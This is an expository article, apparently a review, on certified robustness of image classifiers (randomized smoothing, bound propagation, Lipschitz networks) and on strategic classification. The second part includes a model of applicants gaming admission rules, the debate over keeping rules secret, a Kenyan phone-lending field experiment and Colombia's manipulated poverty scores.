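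The columns also overstate how well the methods would perform in use, because each figure uses the σ that works best at that radius, while a user has to choose one in advance. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured the effect of that choice on the 2022 method. With σ at 0.5, the method certified 64.4% of photographs at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2. With σ at 1, it certified 47.8% at radius 0.5 and 24.0% at radius 2.

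Sun and colleagues' own method chooses σ separately for each photograph. An attacker might change that choice, which would invalidate the proof, so a second smoothed network chooses σ and certifies that the choice stays the same for nearby images. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. They also checked the theorems by computer in the proof language Lean. On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6% of photographs at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. It covers both radii with one system, but the better of the two fixed noise levels still scored higher at every radius they tested.

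### Less than one brightness step

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one number by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 numbers by eight steps each. If the attacker changes all 150,528 numbers equally, the limit is 1/388 of the range, or 0.66 of a step, which is too small a change to store in an ordinary image file. If every altered number moves by one whole step, the certificate covers changes to at most 65,025 numbers, or 43% of them.

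Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the input dimension, gives a certificate for the ℓ∞ norm. For full-size photographs, the radii in the table become:

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ change, in brightness steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 |

Covering the usual ImageNet budget of four steps would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same answer, the procedure could certify a radius of only 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white. If 95% of them agreed, σ would have to be 3.7.

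Three results from February 2020 show that a different kind of noise can't remove this limit. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent and identically distributed across the input numbers. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the numbers. Random noise moves this sum by only about σ√d, whereas an attacker who raises every number by ε moves it by εd, and so catches up with the noise when ε is about σ/√d. More exactly, if p and q are now the true vote shares of the top two classes, the largest ℓ∞ change that smoothing can certify is at most

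σ / (2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√q).

With σ at 0.5 and vote shares of 95% and 5%, this limit comes to 1.04 brightness steps for a full-size photograph. Bell-curve noise guarantees 0.54 steps, so another kind of noise could at most roughly double the guarantee. Some kinds are much worse. For noise spread evenly between −b and b, the certifiable ℓ∞ change is less than 2b/d.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that for smoothing to guarantee robustness to ℓ∞ changes of a fixed size for every possible base classifier, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values. This holds even if the noise in different pixels is related. They concluded that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do. In *Randomized Smoothing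 of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) reached the same 1/√d limit for any certificate that uses only the vote shares.

A larger photograph can tolerate more noise before its subject disappears. If each pixel becomes a block of four by four identical pixels, averaging over the block reduces the noise to a quarter, so the designer can quadruple σ and the ℓ2 radius. But √d also quadruples, so the ℓ∞ guarantee doesn't change. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) tries to ease the problem by smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces, but its guarantee is still for the ℓ2 norm.

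### Following the bounds through each layer

The 1/√d limit applies because smoothing uses only the network's votes. Bound propagation also uses its weights. Suppose an attacker can change each input number by at most ε. A unit that adds up the inputs with weights w₁, …, wₙ can then change by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. This gives a range for every unit in the first layer, and the same kind of calculation then gives ranges for each later layer in turn. If the lowest possible score of the chosen class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, the attacker can't change the answer.

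The ranges quickly become too wide. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units copy it, their difference is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors accumulate until the final ranges overlap and can't be used to certify the classification.

Tighter methods keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs by bounding it with a linear function of them. The program α,β-CROWN, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses to check its networks, combines this with branch and bound. When a unit could be active or inactive, the program can split the problem into those two cases and bound each separately. Given enough time, this determines whether an adversarial example exists, but k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

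Designers can also include the bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns to keep its ranges narrow. RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with 44.73% clean accuracy. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy is provably at least 32.24% and at most 32.64%, its accuracy under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network is more than twice as accurate under attack, but has no such proof.

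Bound propagation does much better than smoothing against pixel changes of up to 8/255. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover all such changes, and Sun's method certified only 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.75.

The disadvantage is scale. The 2026 distillation study still uses seven-layer networks, and its largest images are from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is just 1/255. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (October 2026) tests convolutional networks with about 0.17 to 1.05 million parameters. The denoiser and classifier that Carlini's team used for ImageNet together have 857 million parameters.

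A simpler kind of bound works for larger networks. If a network's score s(x) can change by at most K times the length of a perturbation, no perturbation shorter than |s(x)|/K can change a two-class answer. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a valid K, but often a very loose one. Fifty layers that can each stretch a change by a factor of 1.2 give K ≈ 9,100, even if the network as a whole never stretches a change by nearly that much.

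Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep K at 1 in *LipNeXt* by building the network from operations that never increase distances. Its weight matrices only rotate or reflect their inputs. The network shifts some features sideways by one position instead of using ordinary convolutions, because the team proved that a convolution within a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

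This design made it possible to train networks with one and two billion parameters. The larger one has 41.0% clean accuracy and certifies 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this type. Smoothing certifies more than twice as many photographs at that radius, but needs thousands of noisy copies of each one. LipNeXt needs only one pass per photograph, and its guarantee has no sampling error. Going from one to two billion parameters added only 1.3 points, so size alone seems unlikely to close the gap with smoothing soon.

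### Other changes, wrong answers and running cost

A certificate covers only changes within its stated norm and size. Raising every pixel value in a full-size photograph by one brightness step out of 255 changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.52, so a certificate of radius 1 doesn't cover that change, let alone stickers or different lighting.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If someone has altered a photograph by less than the radius certified for the altered version, the original would have received the same answer, which may have been wrong. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correct answers, but it can still be misleading. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is certifiably robust at every radius. If 90% of files are harmless, a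 malware detector that calls every file harmless has 90% certified accuracy but detects no malware.

The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with this gap for the kind of certificate LipNeXt uses.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation. Cohen's group needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a 2018 graphics card. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 validation photographs takes more than 1,500 hours, as *RRISE* (2026) notes. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but with so few votes the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions inside the certified radius by pushing the vote close to a tie.

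Several 2026 methods reduce the computation required by weakening the guarantee. RRISE trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then uses a calibration set to correct its radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) proposes certificates that take less computation but have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs and may fail for a particular one. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They replace most of the network with a linear approximation around the photograph that is accurate only for small noise. The radius they compute therefore describes the approximation rather than the real network an attacker faces.

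## An admissions rule that counts books: a model of strategic applicants

A strategic applicant weighs the cost of each change against its benefit, whereas the attackers in the image experiments have a fixed budget. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set out the model of this behaviour that most later work builds on. Its example is a school that wants to admit children who will do well. Success at school is closely related to the number of books in the parents' home, so that number could be a useful feature for a classifier trained on past pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The school can then learn little about a child from the number of books.

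### The order of play

The model is a game in which the school moves first:

1. The school has the features of past applicants and knows which of them were qualified. It also knows what it costs to change each feature. It publishes a classifier f.
2. An applicant with true features x sees f and submits features y, which may differ from x. The change costs c(x, y).
3. The school applies f to y.

The applicant's best response is the y that maximises

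(the value of admission, if f accepts y) − c(x, y).

An applicant whom f would refuse looks for the cheapest profile that f accepts. The school wants its decision on y to match the true class of x for as many applicants as possible. In this model, buying books never makes a child a better pupil, so every change counts as gaming.

Brückner and Scheffer's spam game has the same order of play, but they defined its solution for the training sample. Hardt's group defined theirs for the whole population, so they had to prove that a rule learned from past applicants also works on new ones.

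### A standard of 70 and a cutoff of 80

Suppose a child is qualified if their true exam score is at least 70, admission is worth 1, and each faked point costs 0.1. An applicant will then fake up to ten points. (Someone who needs exactly ten breaks even. We assume they fake the points, while Hardt and colleagues assume they don't, which matters only for people at exactly 60 or 70.) If the school publishes a cutoff of 70, everyone from 60 up can reach it, so the school publishes 80 instead.

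| True score | Published cutoff of 70 | Published cutoff of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | refused | refused |
| 65 | fakes 5 points, pays 0.5, admitted | refused |
| 75 | admitted at no cost | fakes 5 points, pays 0.5, admitted |
| 85 | admitted at no cost | admitted at no cost |

If true scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, the lower cutoff wrongly admits 20% of applicants and the higher one makes no mistakes. Either way, 20% of applicants fake points, at an average cost of 0.5. Under the lower cutoff they are unqualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 70, while the higher cutoff forces qualified applicants with true scores between 70 and 80 to cheat to get in.

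In general, the school should raise its cutoff by the value of admission divided by the cost of a faked point. This works only if the new cutoff is no higher than the exam's maximum score. If a faked point cost 0.02, applicants could gain 50 points, and the school would need a cutoff of 120 on an exam with a maximum of 100.

### An algorithm for separable costs

With more than one feature, the school has to choose a whole boundary. Hardt and colleagues solved this problem for separable costs, which have the form

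c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)).

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function g, which gives every profile a price. Going from 50 books to 100 then costs the difference between the two prices. An applicant who can afford one profile can also afford every other profile at the same price, so the school gains nothing by accepting some of them and refusing others. It may as well accept every profile whose price is at least some cutoff s, which leaves only s to choose:

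1. For each past applicant, find the highest price that person could reach, which is normally g(x) plus the value of admission. Each of these prices is a candidate for s. Refusing everybody is another candidate.
2. For each candidate, work out which past applicants would get in after gaming, and count the wrong decisions.
3. Publish the candidate with the fewest.

With enough past applicants, this method comes as close as the school likes to the best accuracy any rule can achieve against gaming. It is also fast, even when the true standard is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn, because gaming blurs the fine distinctions that would make learning hard. However, the best achievable accuracy may be low.

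If g is a weighted sum of the features, the published rule weights each feature by how much it costs to change, regardless of how well it predicts success. This follows from the odd assumption that only the total cost of the profile matters, so lowering one feature offsets the cost of raising another. If a book costs 0.01 and an exam point 0.1, a family could give up ten books and gain an exam point at no cost.

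Hardt's group tested the algorithm on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set the costs of 15 features by hand and let simulated spammers respond according to somewhat different costs. The algorithm beat a standard linear classifier even when there was only a little gaming. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced this setting and found that the accuracy of a classifier that ignored gaming fell from 81% to about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's method builds an approximate best response into training and can use costs that aren't separable. With the right cost function, the method restored accuracy to about 80% in most settings, though Podimata notes that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

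### Why general costs are hard

Hardt and colleagues proved that some cost functions make the school's problem intractable, assuming that P ≠ NP. This assumption means that some problems cannot be solved efficiently even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

In their construction, admission is worth 2 and any two different profiles are either 1.5 or 2.5 apart, so an applicant will move 1.5 to be admitted but not 2.5. Choosing which profiles to accept then amounts to solving 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions with three alternatives each. For any fixed η above zero, no efficient algorithm can always get within 1/N^η of the best accuracy on a population of N profiles. The theorem leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could always get within a fixed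 margin, such as 1%.

Costs equal to the lowest of k separable costs fall between the two extremes. They arise, for example, when a family can choose among k ways of gaming the rule. The group's algorithm still works, but its running time grows like mᵏ for m past applicants. With 1,000 past applicants and five ways of gaming the rule, that is about 10¹⁵ steps.

### The cheapest feature

In many applications, it is more natural to assume that each change has its own cost and that the costs add up. Suppose the school adds 0.2 points per book to the exam score, because that weight predicts success best, and sets a standard of 70 for the combined score. For a cost of 1, an applicant can fake ten exam points or buy 100 books, which add 20 points. Applicants will therefore buy only books, and the school has to publish a cutoff of 90.

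For a linear score with weights w₁, …, wₙ, where changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ, the most that an applicant can add to the score is

value of admission × the largest of |w₁|/a₁, …, |wₙ|/aₙ.

If the existing weights stay fixed, a new feature either raises this maximum or leaves it unchanged, so adding features can make manipulation easier but never harder. The school can avoid this by changing the weights. If it counts each book as 0.1 points, books and exam points are equally good value to the applicant, and the margin falls back to ten. However, the score then predicts success less accurately.

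The effect of input dimension depends on how costs combine. Sundaram and colleagues use the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest gain in score per unit of cost. Suppose there are 100 features, each with a weight of 1 and the same cost per unit of change. If costs are additive, changing all the features gains no more per unit of cost than changing one. If cost is instead the straight-line length of the change, the gain is ten times as large, because changing every feature by 0.1 has a total cost of 1 and adds 10 to the score. Under the ℓ∞ budgets used for images, the gain is 100 times as large. High dimension therefore helps a manipulator most when many small changes have a low combined cost. This is true of pixels but doubtful for an application form on which every false entry needs its own evidence.

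A feature that is cheap to change does the most harm when the cost of changing it differs between people. If some families can buy books at half price, they can add 40 points. A cutoff of 90 then admits their children with scores of 50 or more, while a cutoff of 110 excludes other families' children with scores between 70 and 90. Costs can also change in response to the rule, for instance if booksellers start selling cheap sets to parents. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) gives the first formal model of costs that are uncertain and change in this way.

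### How many past applicants the school needs

The usual measure of how many examples learning requires is the VC dimension of the set of rules under consideration. It is the largest number of inputs to which those rules can give every possible combination of answers. The strategic VC dimension of Sundaram and colleagues counts the answers after everyone has made their best response. To get within ε of the best rule's error rate, a school needs a number of examples proportional to

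(strategic VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

For separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2, however complicated the rules, provided everyone prefers the same outcome. For linear rules with n features and norm costs that are the same for everyone, it is n + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension, so gaming doesn't increase the worst-case number of examples needed to learn a linear rule. Schmidt's theorem that robust learning can need far more examples doesn't contradict this, because it concerns a particular, easy kind of data.

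If each person may have a different cost function, the strategic VC dimension can be infinite even with only two features, and then no number of past applicants guarantees a good rule. The proof assigns each person a polygon of possible changes, shaped so that straight boundaries can produce every pattern of acceptances and refusals.

Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) showed in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* that gaming can make learning impossible even if everyone can move the same distance along a line. Their rules accept only a few isolated scores, and no two rules accept the same score. Without gaming, such rules have a VC dimension of 1. Suppose applicants start at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on, and each can move by up to a third. For any group of these applicants, some rule accepts a score just above the whole number below each member, and accepts no score that anyone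 else can reach. That rule admits the whole group and refuses the rest.

Such rules are unlikely in practice. Filmus and colleagues also proved that learning remains possible if formulas built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the rules and the permitted moves. This covers linear scores, many decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions. The general theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of examples, but the team derived explicit bounds for many common cases.

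### Does secrecy help?

Many institutions keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt's group thought secrecy unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied an institution that sets its rule as though applicants knew it, but doesn't publish it. They define the price of opacity as

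error when applicants respond to their own estimate of the rule − error when they respond to the actual rule.

A small mistake about the cutoff can keep many qualified applicants out. Suppose the school's secret cutoff is 80, but everyone believes it is 79. Qualified applicants between 70 and 79 fake just enough points to reach 79, and those between 79 and 80 fake none. The school refuses both groups, so no qualified applicant below 80 gets a place. If everyone instead believes the cutoff is 81, only those between 70 and 71 give up.

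Ghalme and colleagues proved that everyone whose result changes because of secrecy would have got in under a published rule. Secrecy therefore improves accuracy only if most of these people are unqualified. The price of opacity is positive if the share of the population whose result changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

The researchers simulated gaming with 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. Hiding the rule raised the lender's error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had few past decisions to learn from, and by about four points when each had 4,096. With few past decisions available, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a published rule. These figures apply to a lender that makes its rule stricter to allow for gaming and then hides it. If the lender knew what applicants believed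 about the rule, it could choose one to suit those beliefs.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the institution does know. In one example, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only people from 1.9 up are qualified, and admission is worth faking up to one full point. The highest permitted cutoff is 2. If the school publishes that cutoff, everyone from 1 up can reach it, and only 55% of decisions are correct. Suppose instead that the cutoff is still 2, but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Going from 1.8 to 2 takes another 0.2 points of faking and raises the chance of admission by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 points of faking. Only people who already have at least 1.9 therefore go up to 2, and every decision is correct.

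The example makes secrecy look better than it is. A school that refused everyone would be right 95% of the time, but the model doesn't permit that rule. Applicants between 0.9 and 1.8, who are 45% of the total, also spend resources to reach 1.8 and get nothing for it. Telling applicants that the cutoff is either 1.8 or 2 works no better than silence, because they already believe this. In other cases, ruling out some possible cutoffs helps qualified applicants pass without giving unqualified ones enough information to do the same. Finding the best partial disclosure is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, but the problem has a simple solution when applicants consider all cutoffs in a range equally likely.

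*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes that applicants plan for the worst case instead of weighing probabilities. The institution publishes a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and applicants change their features only if doing so would get them accepted under every rule in the set. For example, a firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are strong in both have little to prepare, while others may find it too much work to prepare for both. The boundary between applicants who respond and those who don't can then have corners, which a single linear rule cannot produce. As a result, accuracy can be higher than any linear rule would achieve even if nobody gamed it. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that the right amount of ambiguity is usually better than full disclosure or complete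 secrecy.

Their result depends heavily on the applicants' caution. Suppose the school with the 70-point standard announces a cutoff somewhere between 70 and 120. Nobody can be sure of admission, so in this model nobody fakes any points, and the school can use 70 as the cutoff and make no mistakes. A real applicant with 65 points would probably fake a few more. Hikri and Rosenfeld simulated their users' behaviour, so their experiments don't test this assumption.

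Applicants often know last year's rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model a school that revises its rule after each applicant, while applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules in which each rule counts γ times as much as the next. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the school's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or ten if γ is 0.9, because applicants keep responding to rules the school has dropped. In other cases the factor is the largest number of true profiles that can all be changed into the same submitted one. An applicant who knows the rule and can't satisfy it submits their true profile, but a misinformed applicant may change theirs anyway, and the school then has to guess the original. These bounds assume that the school doesn't choose its rules at random and that some available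 rule would make no mistakes.

A school can also draw its rule at random for each applicant. Earlier work had shown that if the school keeps the draw secret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule may grow in proportion to the number of applicants. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, proved that a school that reveals each draw before the applicant responds can limit these extra mistakes to about the square root of the number of applicants, the same rate as when applicants don't game the rule. With 10,000 times as many applicants, the guaranteed limit grows by a factor of 100, compared with about 1,000 for the previous best bound. In a simpler case, where some rule makes no mistakes, their algorithm occasionally accepts whoever comes next. That applicant has no reason to change their profile, so the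 school sees the true one.

These results differ mainly in what they assume about applicants' beliefs, and Podimata observes that no model of partial information has become standard. Secrecy helps a school that can predict those beliefs. Otherwise, the school can't predict how applicants will respond to a hidden rule. To predict their response to a published rule, it needs to know only their costs and what admission is worth to them.

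### Preparing for applicants or for attackers

The 70-point example also shows why it helps a designer to know what applicants want. If everyone can move by ten points and wants admission, a cutoff of 80 makes no mistakes. If everyone instead wants to be misclassified, qualified people lower their scores. Anyone between 60 and 80 can then cause an error when the cutoff is 70, as can anyone between 70 and 90 when it is 80. Any cutoff from 70 to 80 leaves a vulnerable range of at least 20 points, which contains 40% of applicants if scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100.

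The cutoff of 80 is correct only if the school has judged costs and incentives correctly. If nobody games the rule, the school wrongly rejects the 20% of applicants between 70 and 80. If faking costs half as much as the school thinks, the school wrongly admits the 20% between 60 and 70.

Ehrenberg and colleagues measured the same trade-off on images. Their strategic training works like adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker attempts only the errors that the expected opponent would want. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, so they considered opponents who want errors within a category, such as a dog classified as a cat, and others who want errors across categories, such as a dog classified as a truck. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks.

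| Trained against | Clean images | Within-category attacks | Cross-category attacks | Attacks aimed at any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 79.8% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Within-category errors | 78.9% | 52.5% | not reported | 40.7% |
| Cross-category errors | 85.1% | not reported | 73.4% | 33.4% |

Training against cross-category attacks raises accuracy by 6.0 points under those attacks and by 5.3 points on clean images, but lowers it by 12.1 points if the attacker will accept any error. Leaving clean accuracy aside, the designer would have to be about 67% sure that the attacker wants a cross-category error for this training to raise expected accuracy. Training against within-category attacks gains less because ordinary attacks already tend to stay within a category, so ordinary adversarial training prepares the classifier for much the same errors.

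On a dataset of road signs with 43 classes, training against attacks that confuse signs of the same type raised accuracy under those attacks from 55.4% to 64.9%. It also raised accuracy against attackers who wanted any error, from 53.9% to 61.7%. In principle, training directly against attackers who want any error should do at least as well on that second measure. Its worse result suggests that adversarial training had not found its best solution, or that the test attack, a version of PGD, was too weak to find all the errors.

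Ehrenberg's group also tried more exact guesses, specifying the one wrong class the opponent wants for each true class. Correct guesses gained at least six points on average. To limit the damage from wrong guesses, the researchers mixed other targets into training, which also reduced the gain from correct ones. Even when they gave every possible target equal weight, the network remained less accurate than an adversarially trained one against the worst opponent it was not specifically trained against. When they considered only unexpected opponents who also wanted cross-category errors, a suitable mixture did slightly better than adversarial training. A designer can therefore benefit from knowing only the general kind of error an opponent wants.

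## Credit and welfare scores: gaming, improvement and field evidence

Most studies of strategic classification test their rules on simulated applicants, who respond exactly as the model assumes. Evidence about real people is scarcer, and two of the best sources are an experiment with a phone app in Kenya and the records used to calculate a poverty score in Colombia.

### Paying people to look rich in Nairobi

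Many Kenyan lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, imitated these lenders with an app that 1,557 people in Nairobi installed. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not what people said or wrote. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the researchers paid people according to characteristics that the app predicted, such as income or intelligence. The experiment had three parts:

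1. In control weeks, payment didn't depend on phone use, which showed how people normally behaved.
2. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.
3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use made it guess, for example, that they were a high earner. The researchers chose at random whether an ordinary or a manipulation-robust rule made the guess, and whether the person saw the formula.

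The second part measured how costly each behaviour was to change. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by z units costs a person ½cz². If the app pays p per unit, the person does best by choosing

z = p/c.

The researchers set the payment p and observed the behaviour z, so they could work out the cost parameter c. With money in cents, c was 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls. A payment of one cent per unit should therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week, but only two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to change their behaviour found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, explains that real borrowers learn tricks over time, so the team held focus groups on how to change each behaviour and discussed the methods with every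 participant.

The ordinary rule was a standard regression fitted to normal behaviour. The robust rule used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond. With one feature, it chooses the constant a and the weight w to minimise the average of

(y − a − w(x + w/c))²,

where x is a person's normal behaviour and y is the payment that their true characteristic calls for. If everyone shifted their behaviour by the same amount w/c, the constant a could cancel the effect. Most of the harm comes from people shifting by different amounts, which the lender can't observe.

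To predict income, the ordinary rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.395 for each outgoing text and added 0.065 for each incoming text. The robust rule cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.107 and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are slightly harder to change. Based on estimates of how hard each behavior is to change, a typical person would send 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule and three fewer under the robust one.

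Participants who saw the formula received a plain-language description of it and an earnings calculator. In one example from the appendix of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the payment started at 200 shillings, rose by 5 for every ten calls made, and fell by 1 for every ten texts sent and by another 1 for every ten evening texts. The next table gives the typical difference (root mean square) between the payments the rules produced and the payments they should have produced, averaged over all the characteristics tested.

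| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. A lender that switched to the robust rule when it disclosed the formula would limit the increase to 9.3%. The gap between the two disclosed rules is statistically reliable across all characteristics, but not for income alone. When the formula was hidden, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people saw it.

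The cost estimates predicted an error of $4.02 for the robust rule, which was close to the actual error, but their prediction of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule was far too high. Phone use was a poor predictor of income to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the variation, and the errors under the disclosed rules were larger than the average payment. Each rule used at most three features so that participants could understand it. The experiment shows that measuring costs can make a simple rule more robust, but a commercial score with hundreds of features might respond differently.

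Few lenders could run such an experiment. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren's team asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for each behaviour. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations, a robust rule based on the guesses predicted income much better than the ordinary rule did, and predicted intelligence about as well.

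### Colombia's poverty score

The Kenyan participants changed their own behaviour, but evidence from Colombia suggests that officials there changed people's survey answers on their behalf. From 1994 to 2003, municipalities interviewed households about their housing, utilities, education and family. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 for the poorest to 100, and urban families with 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people.

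The government gave the formula to municipal officials some time after July 1997. From 1998, scores bunched just below the cutoff of 47, and the number of people dropped sharply just above it. This drop grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no benefits to gain from their answers. Those scores showed no drop at the cutoff, so a change in the economy is unlikely to explain the bunching.

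One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers in the whole dataset, and 97% of them scored below 47. The recorded scores usually matched scores recalculated from the recorded answers, so most of the manipulation must have involved the answers rather than the final score. The drop at the cutoff was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which is consistent with politicians using benefits to win votes.

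Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of these people may have been truly in need. If so, part of the apparent manipulation corrected the formula's failure to identify them.

In the usual model, each applicant has to make their own changes. An official who can edit thousands of records needs much less effort per person, and can alter a feature that the household could never change, such as its recorded schooling. Putting more weight on features that are hard for applicants to change would therefore have done little against this kind of manipulation. For the second census, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret.

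### When a changed feature is an improvement

The Kenyan participants were gaming the rule, because a week of extra phone calls doesn't make someone a high earner. Students, by contrast, can raise an exam score either by cheating or by really improving through study.

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled this choice as a division of effort. A student has a fixed number of hours, and a teacher sees only the marks for an exam and for homework. Suppose an hour of study adds one point to each mark, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 1.5 points to the exam, and an hour of copying adds 1.5 to the homework. If the teacher counts only one mark, cheating on it raises the grade more than studying does. If the teacher adds the two marks, an hour of study raises the total by two points and an hour of either kind of cheating raises it by 1.5, so the student studies. Combining two features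 can therefore reward honest effort even when each feature alone would reward gaming.

If each dishonest hour instead adds three points, the student can match an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, then use the remaining 20 minutes to raise the marks further. No grading rule that rewards higher marks can then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that a designer can encourage a particular mix of effort only if no mix that takes less total effort gives features at least as good. If some rule that rewards higher features can encourage that mix, a weighted sum of the features can too.

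The teacher in this model already knows which activities produce real learning. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in 2020 that a designer needs such causal knowledge. Suppose a lender notices that people with more savings repay more often. Savings may help people repay, or careful people may be more likely both to save and to repay. Both explanations can fit past data equally well, but encouraging people to save would improve repayment only under the first. Any method that reliably found rules that cause improvement would also reveal which explanation was true. Designing for improvement is therefore at least as hard as working out cause and effect, which usually requires experiments or outside knowledge as well as past records.

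### Two results from 2026

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, ask what a lender gains from using only causal features. Suppose an applicant repays if income plus luck is at least 50, where luck is +5 or −5 and hidden from the lender. Applicants with incomes below 45 never repay, those with 55 or more always do, and the rest are uncertain. If the lender sets the cutoff at 55 and everyone can raise their income by at least ten, all the uncertain applicants will move up to 55 and be certain to repay. Poorer applicants who can reach 55 will also repay, and those who can't would not have repaid. The lender makes no mistakes, and the same cutoff still works if applicants become willing to make larger changes.

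Góis and colleagues proved this for any number of causal features, assuming that improving them never makes repayment less likely and that applicants can make large enough changes to outweigh bad luck. A classifier that also uses non-causal features may encourage applicants to put effort into changes that don't help them repay. When luck has no limit, though, non-causal features may still contain useful information, and ignoring them can lose more accuracy than it gains. The team tested these results only on synthetic data.

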